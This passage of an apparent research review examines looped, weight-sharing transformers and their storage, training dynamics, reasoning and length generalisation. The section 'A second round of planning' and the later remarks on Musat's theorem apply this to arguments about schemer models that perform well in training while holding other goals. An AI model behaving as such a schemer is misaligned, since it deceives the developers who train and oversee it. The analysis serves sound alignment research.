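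It could also look for a shortcut. There are four possible sequences of two colours, so a table of all two-step moves has 4N entries and takes 2P parameters. A table of four-step moves takes 8P, and a table of complete walks takes 128P. If parameters grow in proportion to the number of facts, the options are:

| Steps per look-up | Look-ups in sequence | Looped model stores | Untied model stores |
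|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | P | 8P |
| 2 | 4 | 2P | 8P |
| 4 | 2 | 8P | 16P |
| 8 | 1 | 128P | 128P |

An untied model can halve the number of sequential look-ups from eight to four without storing anything more, but a looped model has to store more for every reduction in depth. If fewer parameters do mean a larger volume, then weight sharing strengthens the preference for the step-by-step method over the shortcuts. This is an inference from counting facts in an invented task, and a trained network could have a weaker preference or none.

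A regular map might allow a much simpler shortcut. If the places form a ring, with red always leading one place clockwise and blue one place anticlockwise, the model can subtract the number of blues from the number of reds and move that many places clockwise in one step. Neither model then needs eight look-ups, so looping saves little.

### Measuring the cost of separate copies

In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) measured how much storage a two-step version of this problem requires. They trained small transformers to answer questions such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" about invented people. A model could memorise every answer separately, or look up Bob's mother and then her boss. To do the two lookups, a feed-forward model needs the second fact in a later layer than the first. Any fact might be needed in either step,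 so the model would have to store each one twice.

With 1,000 people, naming one person takes about 10 bits. With 17 relations, a single table of who is related to whom takes about 170,000 bits, two copies take 340,000, and separate answers for all pairs of relations take 2.9 million.

Johnston and colleagues trained models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on facts about 1,000 to 250,000 people. Earlier work had found that transformers can memorise about 2 bits per parameter, and these models reached about 1.6 on one-step questions. If the limit is 2 bits, the results on two-step questions fit a model that stores each fact twice much better than one that stores each fact once or stores a full table of answers. When the models wrote out the intermediate answer before the final one, the results were consistent with storing each fact once. Writing out the intermediate answer lets the model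 run all its layers again on the next token, so it can reuse the same stored facts.

Tests on new questions supported the same conclusion. Johnston and colleagues removed selected facts from the two-step training questions but kept them in the one-step questions. The models succeeded and failed as they would if they stored facts separately for each position, with a fact learned for one position unavailable in the other.

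The evidence has some weaknesses. The capacity estimate tests the 2-bit limit and the two-copy explanation together, and probes trained on the models' activations failed to find the intermediate answers. The models were feed-forward, so the experiment measures the disadvantage of not sharing weights but doesn't show that a looped model would learn to avoid it.

Another experiment suggests that the layer order in which facts are stored is only part of the difficulty. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes an attempt to make models store the first fact in earlier layers than the second by training different ranges of layers on different facts. The models still failed to combine fully synthetic facts. A looped model has every stored fact available on every pass, but it too would have to learn to use the result of one look-up as the input to the next.

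### When the steps differ

The saving also depends on how similar the steps are. Suppose each of the eight steps uses a different map: the first follows roads, the second follows railways, and so on. The shared block must then store all eight maps, plus a selector to choose one on each pass. This takes 8P parameters plus the selector, slightly more than an untied model needs. In general, with m different maps and a selector of s parameters, looping saves (8 − m)P − s parameters.

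Weight sharing also increases computation here. A standard block uses all its weights on every pass, so a block that stores eight maps does the work of eight look-ups per pass, or 64 over eight passes, compared with eight in total for the untied model. A mixture-of-experts block could avoid most of this extra work by running only the sub-network that holds the map needed for each pass.

Language models probably need some steps to differ. Gao and colleagues point out that if a model runs a stack of 48 layers twice, its third layer runs at depths 3 and 51. Earlier studies found that layers at the beginning and end of a network can differ greatly from those in the middle, so the same weights might have to do two rather different jobs. This is one reason the Loopie models repeat each layer immediately instead of repeating the whole stack. In a comparison of the two orders on the 6-billion-parameter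 model, repeating the whole stack worked slightly better at first, but repeating each layer worked better after about 1.2 trillion tokens. That fits the idea that sharing works best between similar steps, though Gao and colleagues note that the earlier studies don't directly show that the two uses conflict.

Huginn addresses the same problem by keeping its input and output layers outside the loop. Weight sharing then lets the middle of the network repeat a computation without adding parameters, but doesn't change how many parameters everything else needs.

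### Weight decay

Many developers train with weight decay, which moves every weight slightly towards zero at each update. In its basic form, this is equivalent to adding a penalty of (c/2)w² to the loss for each weight w, where c sets the strength. The penalty can also be interpreted as a description length. If weights come from a bell curve centred on zero, weights further from zero are less probable and so take more bits to encode, and the number of extra bits is proportional to w².

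Suppose an untied model uses the same weight in eight layers. Its penalty is:

(c/2)(w² + w² + … + w²) = 8 × (c/2)w²

A looped model that runs one layer eight times has only one such weight, so its penalty is (c/2)w². Weight decay penalizes each stored weight once, however often the model uses it.

The number of uses does affect how strongly the training data can counteract decay. Suppose that each use reduces the loss by 0.001 per unit increase in the weight, and that c is 0.01. A separate copy settles at 0.1, where decay balances that benefit. A shared weight gets the benefit of all eight uses and settles at 0.8. If increasing the weight reduces the loss in half of the uses and raises it by the same amount in the other half, the effects cancel and the weight stays near zero. Basic weight decay therefore favours steps that are useful in the same form on many passes.

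This calculation assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, the method most developers use for language models, divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so a gradient eight times as large doesn't produce steps eight times as large. With the usual form of weight decay for Adam, the looped model still has fewer numbers to decay, but it loses most of the advantage of adding up the gradients from eight uses. Weight decay is also an imperfect measure of simplicity, because many networks rescale the output of their layers and can shrink some weights without changing what they compute.

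### Loop inlining

A program can repeat a step by using a loop or by containing several copies of the step's instructions in a row. Replacing a loop with copies is called inlining, or unrolling. It makes the program longer but slightly faster, because the program no longer has to check whether to repeat the step.

Hubinger has argued that speed priors encourage inlining, and that this leads to poor generalisation. If no training problem needs more than eight rounds of a loop, a program with eight written-out copies of the loop body solves them all, but it fails on a problem that needs nine. The argument concerns priors on a program's average or maximum running time. A circuit has no loops, so a prior on circuit depth can't favour written-out copies over a loop.

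An untied network, like a circuit, can represent a repeated step only as separate copies. Training can then adjust each copy to the inputs it receives. For example, if all the walks in the training data start in the north of the map, the first copy has to learn only the northern exits, and the model will fail on a walk that starts in the south. Johnston and colleagues found the same kind of gap when their models learned a fact in one position and couldn't use it in the other.

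Weight sharing partly prevents this kind of specialisation. The block uses the same weights at every step, so an exit it learns for the fifth step is also there for the first, and leaving it out of the first would take extra machinery. But a block with four layers could still contain four slightly different copies of a step. A model could also count its passes in its activations and behave differently on each, though Huginn's random number of passes in training makes such a count harder to rely on. With sharing, a general procedure takes less space to store than a set of special cases, but experiments are needed to show whether trained models continue correctly for more steps than they practised.

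### A second round of planning

These storage requirements affect Hubinger's argument about schemers, which assumes that a schemer's extra reasoning takes time but no parameters because it uses the same general search procedure as the rest of its thinking. That is true of an ordinary program, which can call a procedure repeatedly. In an untied network, however, the layers that perform the search run only once. A schemer would need search layers at one depth to work out that it should do well in training, and more at a later depth to work out how to do its task.

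If a search takes S parameters, the second copy takes up to S more. Carlsmith generously estimates that a schemer saves at most a million parameters by having a simpler goal, so a second copy of about that size would cancel the saving. A looped schemer could run its shared block for more passes and would not need the second copy. On this reasoning, weight sharing removes the extra description length that an untied schemer might need, and leaves only the extra time.

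This inference goes beyond what the storage experiments tested, and it could fail in several ways. If the schemer does both kinds of planning in parallel in the same layers, or treats them as one problem, an untied model wouldn't need a second copy either. Its search might instead consist of specialised habits that don't transfer between the two kinds of planning, so even a looped model would have to store both sets. Weight sharing also helps some honest models. A model that stores only "find out what people want and do it" has to interpret that instruction before acting on it, and a shared block can do both with the same weights.

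### How looping changes the route that training takes

Looping might also change which solutions gradient descent reaches, even among solutions that need the same amount of storage. Gong, Liu and Teng (2025), in *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones*, propose an explanation based on the loss landscape. In this landscape, each parameter setting is a point on a map, the model's error is the height of the ground at that point, and training moves downhill.

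They describe this landscape as a river at the bottom of a valley. The error changes slowly along the river and rises more steeply in other directions. What they call a U-shaped valley has sides that are about equally steep and a broad, flat floor, so training can get stuck there. A V-shaped valley has a narrow channel, and its steepness varies greatly between directions. Training bounces from side to side in it, which also moves it further down the river.

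Gong and colleagues trained two toy models, each with a single attention layer, to predict the last item in short artificial sequences. One model ran the layer once and the other looped it three times. Both quickly learned the most probable sequences. The model without looping then stopped improving on the least probable ones, while the looped model's accuracy on them rose from about 45% to 55% after the 150th pass through the data.

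The researchers also measured the curvature of the landscape during training. The curvature around the single-pass model soon settled into a simple pattern and then hardly changed. The landscape around the looped model first became flatter, then developed a wider range of steep directions, and finally stabilised. They conjecture from these measurements that looping creates V-shaped valleys.

Their theorems assume that conjecture. In a simplified landscape, they prove that the largest possible push along the river is proportional to the sum of 1/h over the valley's directions, where h is the curvature in each direction. Curvatures of 1 and 1 give a sum of 2, while curvatures of 10 and 0.05 give about 20, so the uneven valley allows a much larger push, other things being equal. With further assumptions, they prove that training ends with a lower error in a V-shaped valley, but they do not prove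 that looping produces one.

The account also differs from a simplicity prior. Gong and colleagues call a sequence complex if it is improbable, but the rule for predicting an improbable sequence may still take few bits to write down. Their looped model learned more of the difficult cases, possibly through a simpler algorithm, a more complicated one or extra memorisation. If they are right, looping works partly by changing the route training takes, whereas Hubinger's argument about simplicity and speed assumes that the route makes little difference.

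Gong and colleagues also prove that, under some assumptions, the gradients of the single-pass and looped models never point in opposing directions for two of the attention layer's weight matrices, so early progress by the single-pass model should also help a looped one. They then trained a model with one pass and switched to three after 100 to 150 epochs. It matched the performance of a model looped from the start and trained about 1.26 times as fast. This suggests that, at least on their task, looping matters mostly late in training.

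However, the toy experiment compared models with equal numbers of parameters, so the looped model may have learned the harder sequences only because it applied its layer three times as often.

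## Do looped models memorise less and reason better?

Saunshi and colleagues compared looped and untied models at equal compute, which Gong and colleagues' toy experiment did not do, and also at equal parameter count. They concluded that looped models have an inductive bias towards reasoning, although these models predict text less well and memorise less than untied models of equal depth.

We can infer that looping biases training towards short general methods over long tables of answers only if weight sharing itself causes the effect and a better reasoning score means a shorter algorithm.

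### Tasks that need depth but few parameters

Saunshi and colleagues began with three artificial tasks. In the first, a model adds as many as 32 three-digit numbers. It sees about 200 million sums in training, but there are 10^96 possible lists of 32 such numbers, so memorising answers can't help.

The second task uses a string of 256 letters from a four-letter alphabet. Starting from the last letter, the model finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the same letter, moves to the letter just after it, and repeats this up to 32 times. The third task uses a set of equations that define quantities in terms of one another, with arithmetic modulo 7, so a random guess is right about 14% of the time.

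| Task (full depth) | Untied, full depth | One layer, run once | One layer, looped to full depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 numbers (12) | 100.0% | 0.0% | 99.6% |
| 32 hops through a string (6) | 99.6% | 49.0% | 99.5% |
| Equations modulo 7 (8) | 73.2% | 24.5% | 73.2% |

A single looped layer matched untied models with 6 to 12 times as many parameters, so these tasks need depth but not many parameters. The results don't show which solution training prefers, because the looped and deep untied models scored almost the same and may have learned the same method. For addition, Saunshi and colleagues reported the best of three runs because they wanted to know what each design could learn.

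On the string task, the looped model learned a faster method than following one hop at a time. At one hop per pass, its six passes would have covered only six of the 32 hops, so it must have combined hops. It could, for example, work out where one hop leads from every position, then use those results to jump two hops, then four, and so on. Saunshi and colleagues prove that a one-layer looped transformer can solve the task for p hops in ⌊log₂ p⌋ + 2 passes. For 32 hops that is seven passes, close to the six that the trained model used.

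### Language models at equal parameters and equal compute

In their main experiment, Saunshi and colleagues trained a 24-layer language model on 250 billion tokens. The main text gives its size as 1 billion parameters, but the appendix gives 1.5 billion. They also trained models with 12, 8, 6 or 4 layers of the same size, either running the layers once or looping them to a depth of 24.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely tokens. Closed-book questions require facts from the training data, while open-book questions come with a passage that contains the answer. The maths problems are short word problems, and the "reasoning primitives" are exercises in keeping track of variables.

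| Model | Perplexity | Closed-book | Open-book | Maths | Primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 1 | 7.40 | 11.2% | 33.9% | 29.3% | 47.5% |
| 12 × 1 | 8.16 | 8.2% | 26.9% | 26.7% | 35.7% |
| 12 × 2 | 7.90 | 9.3% | 30.8% | 34.3% | 51.2% |
| 4 × 1 | 10.12 | 1.8% | 13.8% | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| 4 × 6 | 8.79 | 6.7% | 26.2% | 24.8% | 56.9% |

Looping the 4-layer model six times closed 48% of the gap to the 24-layer model in perplexity and 52% on closed-book questions. It closed 61% of the gap on open-book questions and 77% on maths problems. It closed 133% on the primitives, meaning it beat the 24-layer model.

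Looped models therefore memorise less only at equal compute. At equal parameters, looping raised the 4-layer model's closed-book score from 1.8% to 6.7%.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured the cost in prediction more precisely. They trained 116 models with an effective depth of 20, in which a middle block ran once, twice, four times or eight times. They then fitted a formula that converts a looped model into an untied one that predicts text equally well:

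equivalent parameters = parameters used once + r^φ × parameters in the loop

If φ were 1, a block run r times would be as good as r separate blocks, and if φ were 0, repeating it would add nothing. The best fit was φ = 0.46, so a block run four times is equivalent to about 1.9 separate blocks. A looped model with 410 million parameters predicted text about as well as an untied one with 580 million, but it took as much compute to train as an untied one with 1 billion.

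The exponent depends on the model's design and training method. It fell to 0.38 when Schwethelm and colleagues used a common shortcut that computes gradients only for the last few passes, and rose to 0.65 when they added parallel channels that carry information between passes.

A model that predicts text better usually does better on other tasks too, so Saunshi and colleagues also compared models at equal perplexity. They tested the 12 × 1 and 12 × 2 models repeatedly during training and plotted their scores against perplexity. At the same perplexity, the two models scored similarly on closed-book questions, but the looped model scored higher on open-book questions and maths problems. Better prediction alone therefore doesn't explain its reasoning scores. Extra computation could still explain them, because the models had the same number of parameters but the looped one did twice as much computation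 per token.

To study the effect of depth, they looped four layers between 1 and 12 times and compared the results with untied models of the same depths. In both cases, a simple relation fitted the scores:

accuracy = α log(D) + β

D is the effective depth, and each doubling of it adds the same number of points, whether from 4 layers to 8 or from 24 to 48. On the reasoning primitives, α was 1.19 times as large for looping as for adding new layers. On the other tasks, looping did better relative to adding new layers when the task required more reasoning.

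The individual scores make the contrast between memory and reasoning less clear. Two of the four primitives only require the model to look up a value, such as b when a = 1, b = 2 and c = 6. The other two add a link, such as c = a, that the model must follow. On the look-ups, the looped 4 × 6 model scored 88% and 90%, while the 24-layer model scored about 72% on both. On the linked problems, both models scored between 22% and 25%. Almost all of the looped model's advantage therefore came from finding values in the text rather than combining steps.

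The pattern also depends on which layers repeat. Saunshi and colleagues tested a model that stores 12 layers and loops only the middle four, again to a depth of 24. It scored 11.0% on closed-book questions, compared with 11.2% for the 24-layer model. That closed 94% of the gap, compared with 78% on open-book questions and 62% on maths problems. In this design, looping helped factual recall more than maths.

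### Storing facts and combining them

A closed-book question tests whether a model has both stored a fact and can retrieve it. Zhu and colleagues tried to separate storage from use by training small models on artificial data.

To measure storage, they generated biographies of 20,000 to 500,000 people. Besides a name, each person had random attributes, such as a university and an employer, which took about 48 bits to specify. Models with 1 million to 40 million parameters trained on each biography 1,000 times. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter whether they ran their layers once or four times.

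Looped models therefore remember less at equal compute because they have fewer parameters to store facts in. The result is not evidence that weight sharing itself discourages memorisation, since looped models stored as much information per parameter as untied ones. But the test could hardly have detected such an effect, because random attributes have no description much shorter than a list of them. Even a learner with a strong simplicity prior would have to store the list.

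Closed-book scores rose when Saunshi and colleagues looped a model without adding parameters, despite the equal storage limits. The models were probably below their limit, because ordinary text repeats most facts far fewer than 1,000 times. Extra passes may also help a model retrieve a fact it has already stored.

To test how well models combine what they know, Zhu and colleagues used nested arithmetic expressions modulo 23. The required knowledge is small, since three tables of 23 × 23 results cover addition, subtraction and multiplication. But the hardest expressions contain 24 operations, and the model has to answer without writing out any steps. On those expressions, the models scored as follows:

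| Layers stored | Run once | Looped to a depth of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5% | 78.0% |
| 3 | 11.0% | 92.2% |
| 6 | 20.0% | 35.1% |
| 12 | 34.8% | – |

The untied 12-layer model used as much compute per token as the looped models and could have represented any of their solutions, so its low score must come from the solution that training found. But training ran for a fixed number of steps, and the untied model might have caught up with more. When Zhu and colleagues trained the models on expressions with at most 10 operations, the untied model scored 93.6%, not far below the 3 × 4 model's 97.9%.

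Their other test used questions about 500 invented people. Each question chained three relations, one more than in "Who is the teacher of the instructor of A?" The researchers trained models on some of the 800,000 possible questions and tested the models on others. Given the same 120,000 training questions, six layers looped four times learned faster and reached a higher accuracy than six layers run once.

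The looped model also beat an untied 24-layer model, but that comparison is less reliable because the 24-layer model did not do significantly better than the 6-layer one. Zhu and colleagues suspect this was due to chance or insufficient tuning.

The looped model had enough space to memorise every training answer, so lack of space can't have forced it to combine facts. Its six layers have about 75 million parameters, which can store about 150 million bits at 2 bits per parameter. The answers to all 120,000 training questions take up only about 800,000 bits, and the separate facts take up at most about 66,000. The model still learned a method that worked on new questions. The 6-layer untied model had just as much space and did worse, though it also had only a quarter of the depth.

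Zhu and colleagues conjecture that an untied model has to learn the same step separately at several depths, so training searches a larger set of functions and needs more examples. Weight sharing would then act as a simplicity prior of the kind the map-reading example suggests, but they haven't tested whether this explains their results.

They also looked for the same pattern in Ouro on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. Going from one pass to four raised accuracy from 31% to 79% in elementary mathematics but only from 36% to 39% in global facts. This compares a looped model with itself after fewer passes, so it can't isolate the effect of weight sharing. The subjects also don't divide neatly into reasoning and knowledge. Accuracy rose from 39% to 80% in high-school government and politics but only from 27% to 36% in abstract algebra.

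### Is weight sharing the cause?

If looped models memorise less only because they have fewer parameters, then a model with very similar layers but a full set of parameters might reason better without memorising less. To train such a model, Saunshi and colleagues took the 24-layer untied design and added a loss term that pushes each block of four layers to resemble the next.

They measured the resemblance by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two sets of weights that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. By the end of training it was around 0.98 or higher. At 0.98, two sets of weights of equal magnitude still differ by about 20% of that magnitude, which leaves room for each layer to store different facts.

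| 24-layer model | Perplexity | Closed-book | Open-book | Maths | Primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.40 | 11.2% | 33.9% | 29.3% | 47.5% |
| With similar blocks | 7.38 | 12.5% | 36.2% | 36.4% | 57.2% |

The two models have the same number of parameters and use the same amount of compute per token, so neither size nor compute can explain the better scores. The scores may be better because the layers are more similar, or because the added term helped training in some other way. The term's strength also matters. At a tenth of the strength, the score on the primitives fell to 42.5%, below the ordinary model's.

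Layers can also be similar because they started as copies. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) studied models "grown" by training a shallow network and repeatedly inserting copies of its middle layers. After each insertion, training can change the copies independently. The finished model has as many parameters as an ordinary model of the same depth but takes about 80% as much compute to train, because it has fewer layers in the early stages.

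The researchers compared grown, looped and ordinary models at two sizes. The larger models use a 24-layer, 1.7-billion-parameter design and trained on about 400 billion tokens. Lower loss is better, as with perplexity.

| Model | Layers stored | Effective depth | Loss | Closed-book | Maths | Primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24 | 24 | 1.96 | 18.6% | 13.6% | 34.6% |
| Grown | 24 | 24 | 1.96 | 19.1% | 18.2% | 48.0% |
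| Ordinary | 12 | 12 | 2.01 | 17.3% | 5.4% | 35.4% |
| Looped, whole stack | 12 | 24 | 2.07 | 15.3% | 3.3% | 41.2% |
| Looped, middle only | 12 | 24 | 2.05 | 17.0% | 6.9% | 39.9% |

The grown model did best on both maths and the primitives, although it never shared weights between layers, so exact sharing is not necessary for this kind of improvement. As with the similarity term, the improvement came without limiting parameters or adding compute.

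The looped models again beat the 24-layer ordinary model on the primitives, which here include copying words as well as tracking variables. But Kapl and colleagues' 12 × 2 model trailed the 24-layer model by 10 points in maths, whereas Saunshi and colleagues' had led by 5. It even had a higher loss than the ordinary 12-layer model, which used half as much computation. Kapl and colleagues used training settings chosen for ordinary models, and note that tuning them for looped models might help.

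The training data had a larger effect on maths scores than any of these designs. When Kapl and colleagues raised the share of maths text to 20% for the last 15% of training, the ordinary 24-layer model's score rose from 13.6% to 33.0%, and the score of the model with a looped middle rose from 6.9% to 27.0%.

Grown and looped models also resemble each other internally. Both rely more on their later layers than ordinary models do, and in both, attention's contribution rises and falls every four layers, which is the size of the copied or looped block. When Kapl and colleagues took a trained grown model and ran one of its middle four-layer blocks again, accuracy on a word-copying task as much as doubled. One repeat gave most of the gain, and many repeats made the model worse. Ordinary models rarely benefited from repeats.

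Growing a model thus seems to produce blocks that can work as repeatable steps, even though training did not require them to. But the resemblance to looped models is limited. Swapping a single layer badly damaged a model that looped its whole stack, but did much less harm to the grown model or to one that looped only its middle layers.

Kapl and colleagues also found better evidence of chained reasoning than the original primitives had given. Before fine-tuning, most of their models were near chance on variable problems with one or two links. After fine-tuning on 64 examples, the grown model and the one with a looped middle rose above chance, while the ordinary model was still close to it after 128. So the looped and grown models needed fewer examples to learn to follow links.

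*Training-Free Looped Transformers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies looping to ordinary pretrained models without changing any weights. Any benefit must come from the extra computation, because training had selected a solution before looping began.

Simply repeating a middle block made the models worse. In one test, average accuracy over 16 tasks fell by almost 18 points, to 37.9%, when the block ran six times. Chen and colleagues argue that later layers have learned to process the output of a single pass, and repetition carries the state too far. They therefore made each of K passes move the state only part of the way:

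new state = (1 − 1/K) × old state + (1/K) × block's output

With K = 4, each pass moves the state a quarter of the way towards the block's output. A version of this method improved results by more than 0.3 points in 27 of 45 combinations of model and benchmark, and changed them by 0.3 points or less in another 12. The largest gains were on difficult, knowledge-heavy multiple-choice exams. On one, MMLU-Pro, a 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 57.1% to 59.8%. When the researchers fixed all settings in advance for a 30-billion-parameter model, the gains on eight accuracy benchmarks ranged from 0.2 to 1.1 points.

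Extra passes can help a model use facts it already stores, so a gain from looping doesn't by itself show that training produced a simpler algorithm. Plain repetition fails, which shows that ordinary training doesn't usually produce blocks that work when repeated. Training with shared or copied layers helps, though the gains from growing and from the similarity term suggest that resemblance between layers matters more than strict sharing.

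### From reasoning scores to description length

Even if weight sharing improves reasoning, looped models may not be biased towards short algorithms. Reasoning benchmarks only count correct answers, and a model can score higher because it has learned a shorter method, has learned a longer but more accurate one, or runs the same method for more steps. The small number of parameters isn't evidence of this bias either, because the developer chose that number before training.

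One standard way to compare the simplicity of models fairly is to add the bits needed to write down each model to the bits needed to encode its training text using the model. We can do this roughly for the largest pair of models that Schwethelm and colleagues trained, both on 47 billion tokens. The model that looped its middle block four times had about 670 million fewer parameters than the untied one, but it needed about 0.088 more bits to encode each token, or 4.1 billion more in total.

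Which model is simpler overall depends on how many bits each parameter counts for. The two totals are equal at about 6 bits. The looped model gives the shorter description at 16 bits, a common precision for storing weights, but the untied model does at 2 bits, the amount per parameter that models can use to store facts. This calculation assumes that the difference in loss on new text also holds for the training text.

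The questions about three relations come closer to testing which kind of solution training tends to produce. Either a table of answers or a method for combining facts would fit the training questions, and the models had room for either. Looped models learned a general method from fewer examples. But Zhu and colleagues didn't measure the length of the algorithms their models learned, and a model that fails on new questions may have learned something other than a table.

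There is also some theoretical support for a link between looping and short programs. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, analyses idealised looped transformers that can be as wide as necessary, run for as many passes as necessary, and use a memory that grows with each pass. Every weight is a multiple of some small step δ, up to a fixed maximum. For any function f that such a network can compute on all inputs, Musat proves that:

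smallest possible sum of |w|^p / δ^p ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

The sum is over all weights w, and K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f. The ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. With p = 2, the left side is proportional to the penalty in basic weight decay. For example, if the shortest program has a million bits, the right side is about 50,000, which corresponds to 50,000 weights of the smallest non-zero size. The logarithm appears because the position of each non-zero weight also carries information.

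Musat cites a related result by Arthur Jacot that ties the size of the weights to the size of a circuit in networks without loops. The two results match the contrast in Bushnaq's sketch between networks that reuse parameters and networks that don't.

However, Musat's theorem concerns only the network with the smallest weights, which gradient descent may never find. Musat's preliminary work also suggests that common starting distributions over weights don't reproduce Solomonoff's prior over programs. The theorem therefore doesn't supply the missing proof that short programs fill more of a looped network's parameter space.

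It is also too coarse to settle the argument about schemers. The proof allows an error in program length proportional to the size of the weights, which is about 50,000 units in the example of a million-bit program. A schemer's simpler goal saves at most about 50 bits on Carlsmith's pointer estimate.

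## Do looped models learn one procedure that extends to longer problems?

If weight sharing favours a short program that repeats, a looped model should be able to solve longer problems than it trained on by running for more passes. An untied model can't do this because it has a fixed number of layers. Solving longer problems is therefore more direct evidence of a repeated procedure than a good reasoning score.

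*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) ran an early version of this test on small recurrent networks, with tasks such as mazes and prefix sums. In the prefix-sum task, the network reads a string of zeros and ones and outputs, at each position, 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even. For the string 1 0 1 1, the answers are 1 1 0 1. Networks trained on 32-bit strings solved more than 90% of test strings with 40 or 44 bits when they ran for extra passes. Feed-forward networks did far worse. But 44 bits is not much longer than 32, and later work on transformers has tested larger increases in problem length and examined what happens inside the model.

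### Facts that training never combined

Johnston and colleagues' results suggested that feed-forward models store each fact twice to answer two-step questions, but they didn't test whether looping removes the need to. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*. They invented 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts linking them, then trained small transformers on all the facts individually and on about 274,000 two-step questions that used only 95% of the facts. The hardest test used two-step questions built entirely from the other 5%, which the models had seen only individually.

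A block of four layers learned to answer these questions if it ran at least twice, but failed completely if it ran only once. An untied eight-layer model, which uses the same compute as four layers looped twice, never scored above zero however long it trained. It could often find the intermediate entity, but it hadn't stored the second fact in layers late enough to use after that step. The training data didn't reward it for also storing such facts in later layers. The looped model doesn't need these extra copies, because every stored fact is available on every pass.

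The looped model learned this in three stages. It first memorised the training questions, then became able to answer new questions built from the 95%, and finally became able to combine facts from the 5%, thousands of epochs (full runs through the training data) after memorising the training set. Kohli and colleagues also decoded the model's internal states. Early in training, they found the final answer without the intermediate entity, as one would expect from a table of answers. Later in training, the intermediate entity appeared before the answer. So even where sharing leads to the general method, memorisation can come much earlier, and a developer who stopped training soon after the model fitted its data would have ended up with a table of answers.

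### Longer chains

In a second experiment, training began with two-step questions and added another step each time the model reached 95% accuracy on new questions. A model trained with eight passes learned chains of up to 16 steps, and could solve chains of 24 with more passes at test time. A model trained with six passes learned up to 13 steps and could solve 17 with more passes. Without extra passes, no model solved chains longer than those it had trained on, and extra passes did not help models trained with four or fewer.

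Part of the eight-pass model's advantage over the six-pass model comes from having trained on longer chains. When Kohli and colleagues limited all training chains to 12 steps, the eight-pass model still reached 19 steps and the six-pass model reached 14. Untied models with 8, 16 and 24 layers learned shorter chains than looped models of the same effective depth and never extended to longer ones.

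The pace of learning also suggests that looped models can find one rule and reuse it. One model, trained with a random number of passes between two and eight, needed more than 1.3 million updates to master chains of up to four steps, but then reached 19 steps with very few more updates. A model that had learned 20 steps needed as few as 50 updates to exceed 90% accuracy on 21-step chains.

A model can answer long problems correctly without following the whole chain. In an earlier version of the experiment, models trained on chains of up to 40 steps seemed to solve chains of 80. Kohli and colleagues then replaced parts of the model's internal state with states from another question, and found that the answer depended mostly on the last few relations in the chain. If a relation can lead from several entities to the same one, different starting points merge after enough steps, and the last few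 relations nearly determine the answer. To prevent merging, the team rebuilt the data so that no relation leads from two entities to the same one. The results above come from the rebuilt data.

Even there, too many passes did harm, a problem known as overthinking. The margin between the model's scores for the correct answer and its closest rival grew with each pass up to a peak, then shrank. The peak was lower for longer chains, so they had less margin to lose. Training with a random number of passes slowed the decline, but a model trained this way still gained nothing beyond about 15 passes.

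### Why the input has to return on every pass

Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, explains overthinking in terms of fixed points, which are states that another pass through the block leaves unchanged. A model that can run for any number of passes without getting worse has to reach a fixed point.

Suppose the state is a single number that starts at the input, and each pass halves it:

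new state = 0.5 × old state

Every input ends up at zero, so the model forgets what it was asked. After 30 passes, changing the input by 1 changes the state by less than a billionth, which gives training almost nothing to learn from. If each pass multiplied the state by 1.5 instead, the state would grow without limit. But suppose the model adds the input again on each pass:

new state = 0.5 × old state + input

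The state now settles at twice the input, wherever it starts. It is stable and still depends on the question.

Labovich proves a general version of this contrast. If a looped network receives its input only at the start, then for almost all weight settings its fixed points are isolated and are the same for every input, so the input can only determine which one the network reaches. If the network receives the input on every pass, as Huginn does, the fixed point can change smoothly with the input.

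Training also has to find weights that produce such fixed points. Rescaling the state after each pass helps because it dampens small disturbances. In one trained sudoku model, a disturbance near the fixed point shrank to at most about 0.96 of its size per pass in the long run. Without the rescaling, the same calculation gave growth by a factor of 5.59.

Labovich trained single-layer looped models with up to 30 passes and tested them on harder problems with 500 passes. The prefix-sum models trained on 32-bit inputs. The table gives the best average over ten runs for each design.

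| Model | 512-bit prefix sums | Hard sudoku | Hard chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, input only at the start | 0.0% | 8.5% | 17.2% |
| Looped, input on every pass | 95.6% | 21.3% | 36.8% |
| Looped, input on every pass and rescaling | 99.9% | 34.7% | 41.3% |
| Untied, 15 layers | – | 0.2% | 40.5% |

Some models that received their input only at the start solved 95% of new 32-bit strings but failed at 512 bits, so they generalized to new strings but not to much longer ones. On chess, which Labovich considers the least iterative of the three tasks, the untied model did about as well as the best looped one. The untied model had far more parameters than the looped models but ran far fewer layers, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of weight sharing.

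*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in untrained 12-layer models. No design was stable unless the input was repeated, which allowed stable fixed points for most ways of rescaling the state. Ouro's rescaling was unstable even with the repeated input, though training could change that.

These conditions are necessary but not sufficient for running indefinitely. Kohli and colleagues' main models received their input only at the start and still solved chains longer than those in training, but only for a limited number of passes. Adding the input on every pass didn't stop their overthinking. Labovich's analysis also describes only what happens near a fixed point, and a model may start too far away to reach it.

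### How much each pass does

A stable final answer doesn't show how the model computed it. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with tasks equivalent to shuffling a few cards. The model receives a list of shuffles and has to give the order of the cards after each one. It could combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on, which would take only about five rounds for 32 shuffles. Earlier work found that ordinary transformers learn this kind of method. The looped models instead worked from left to right, and each pass extended the correct part of the answer by a roughly constant number of positions.

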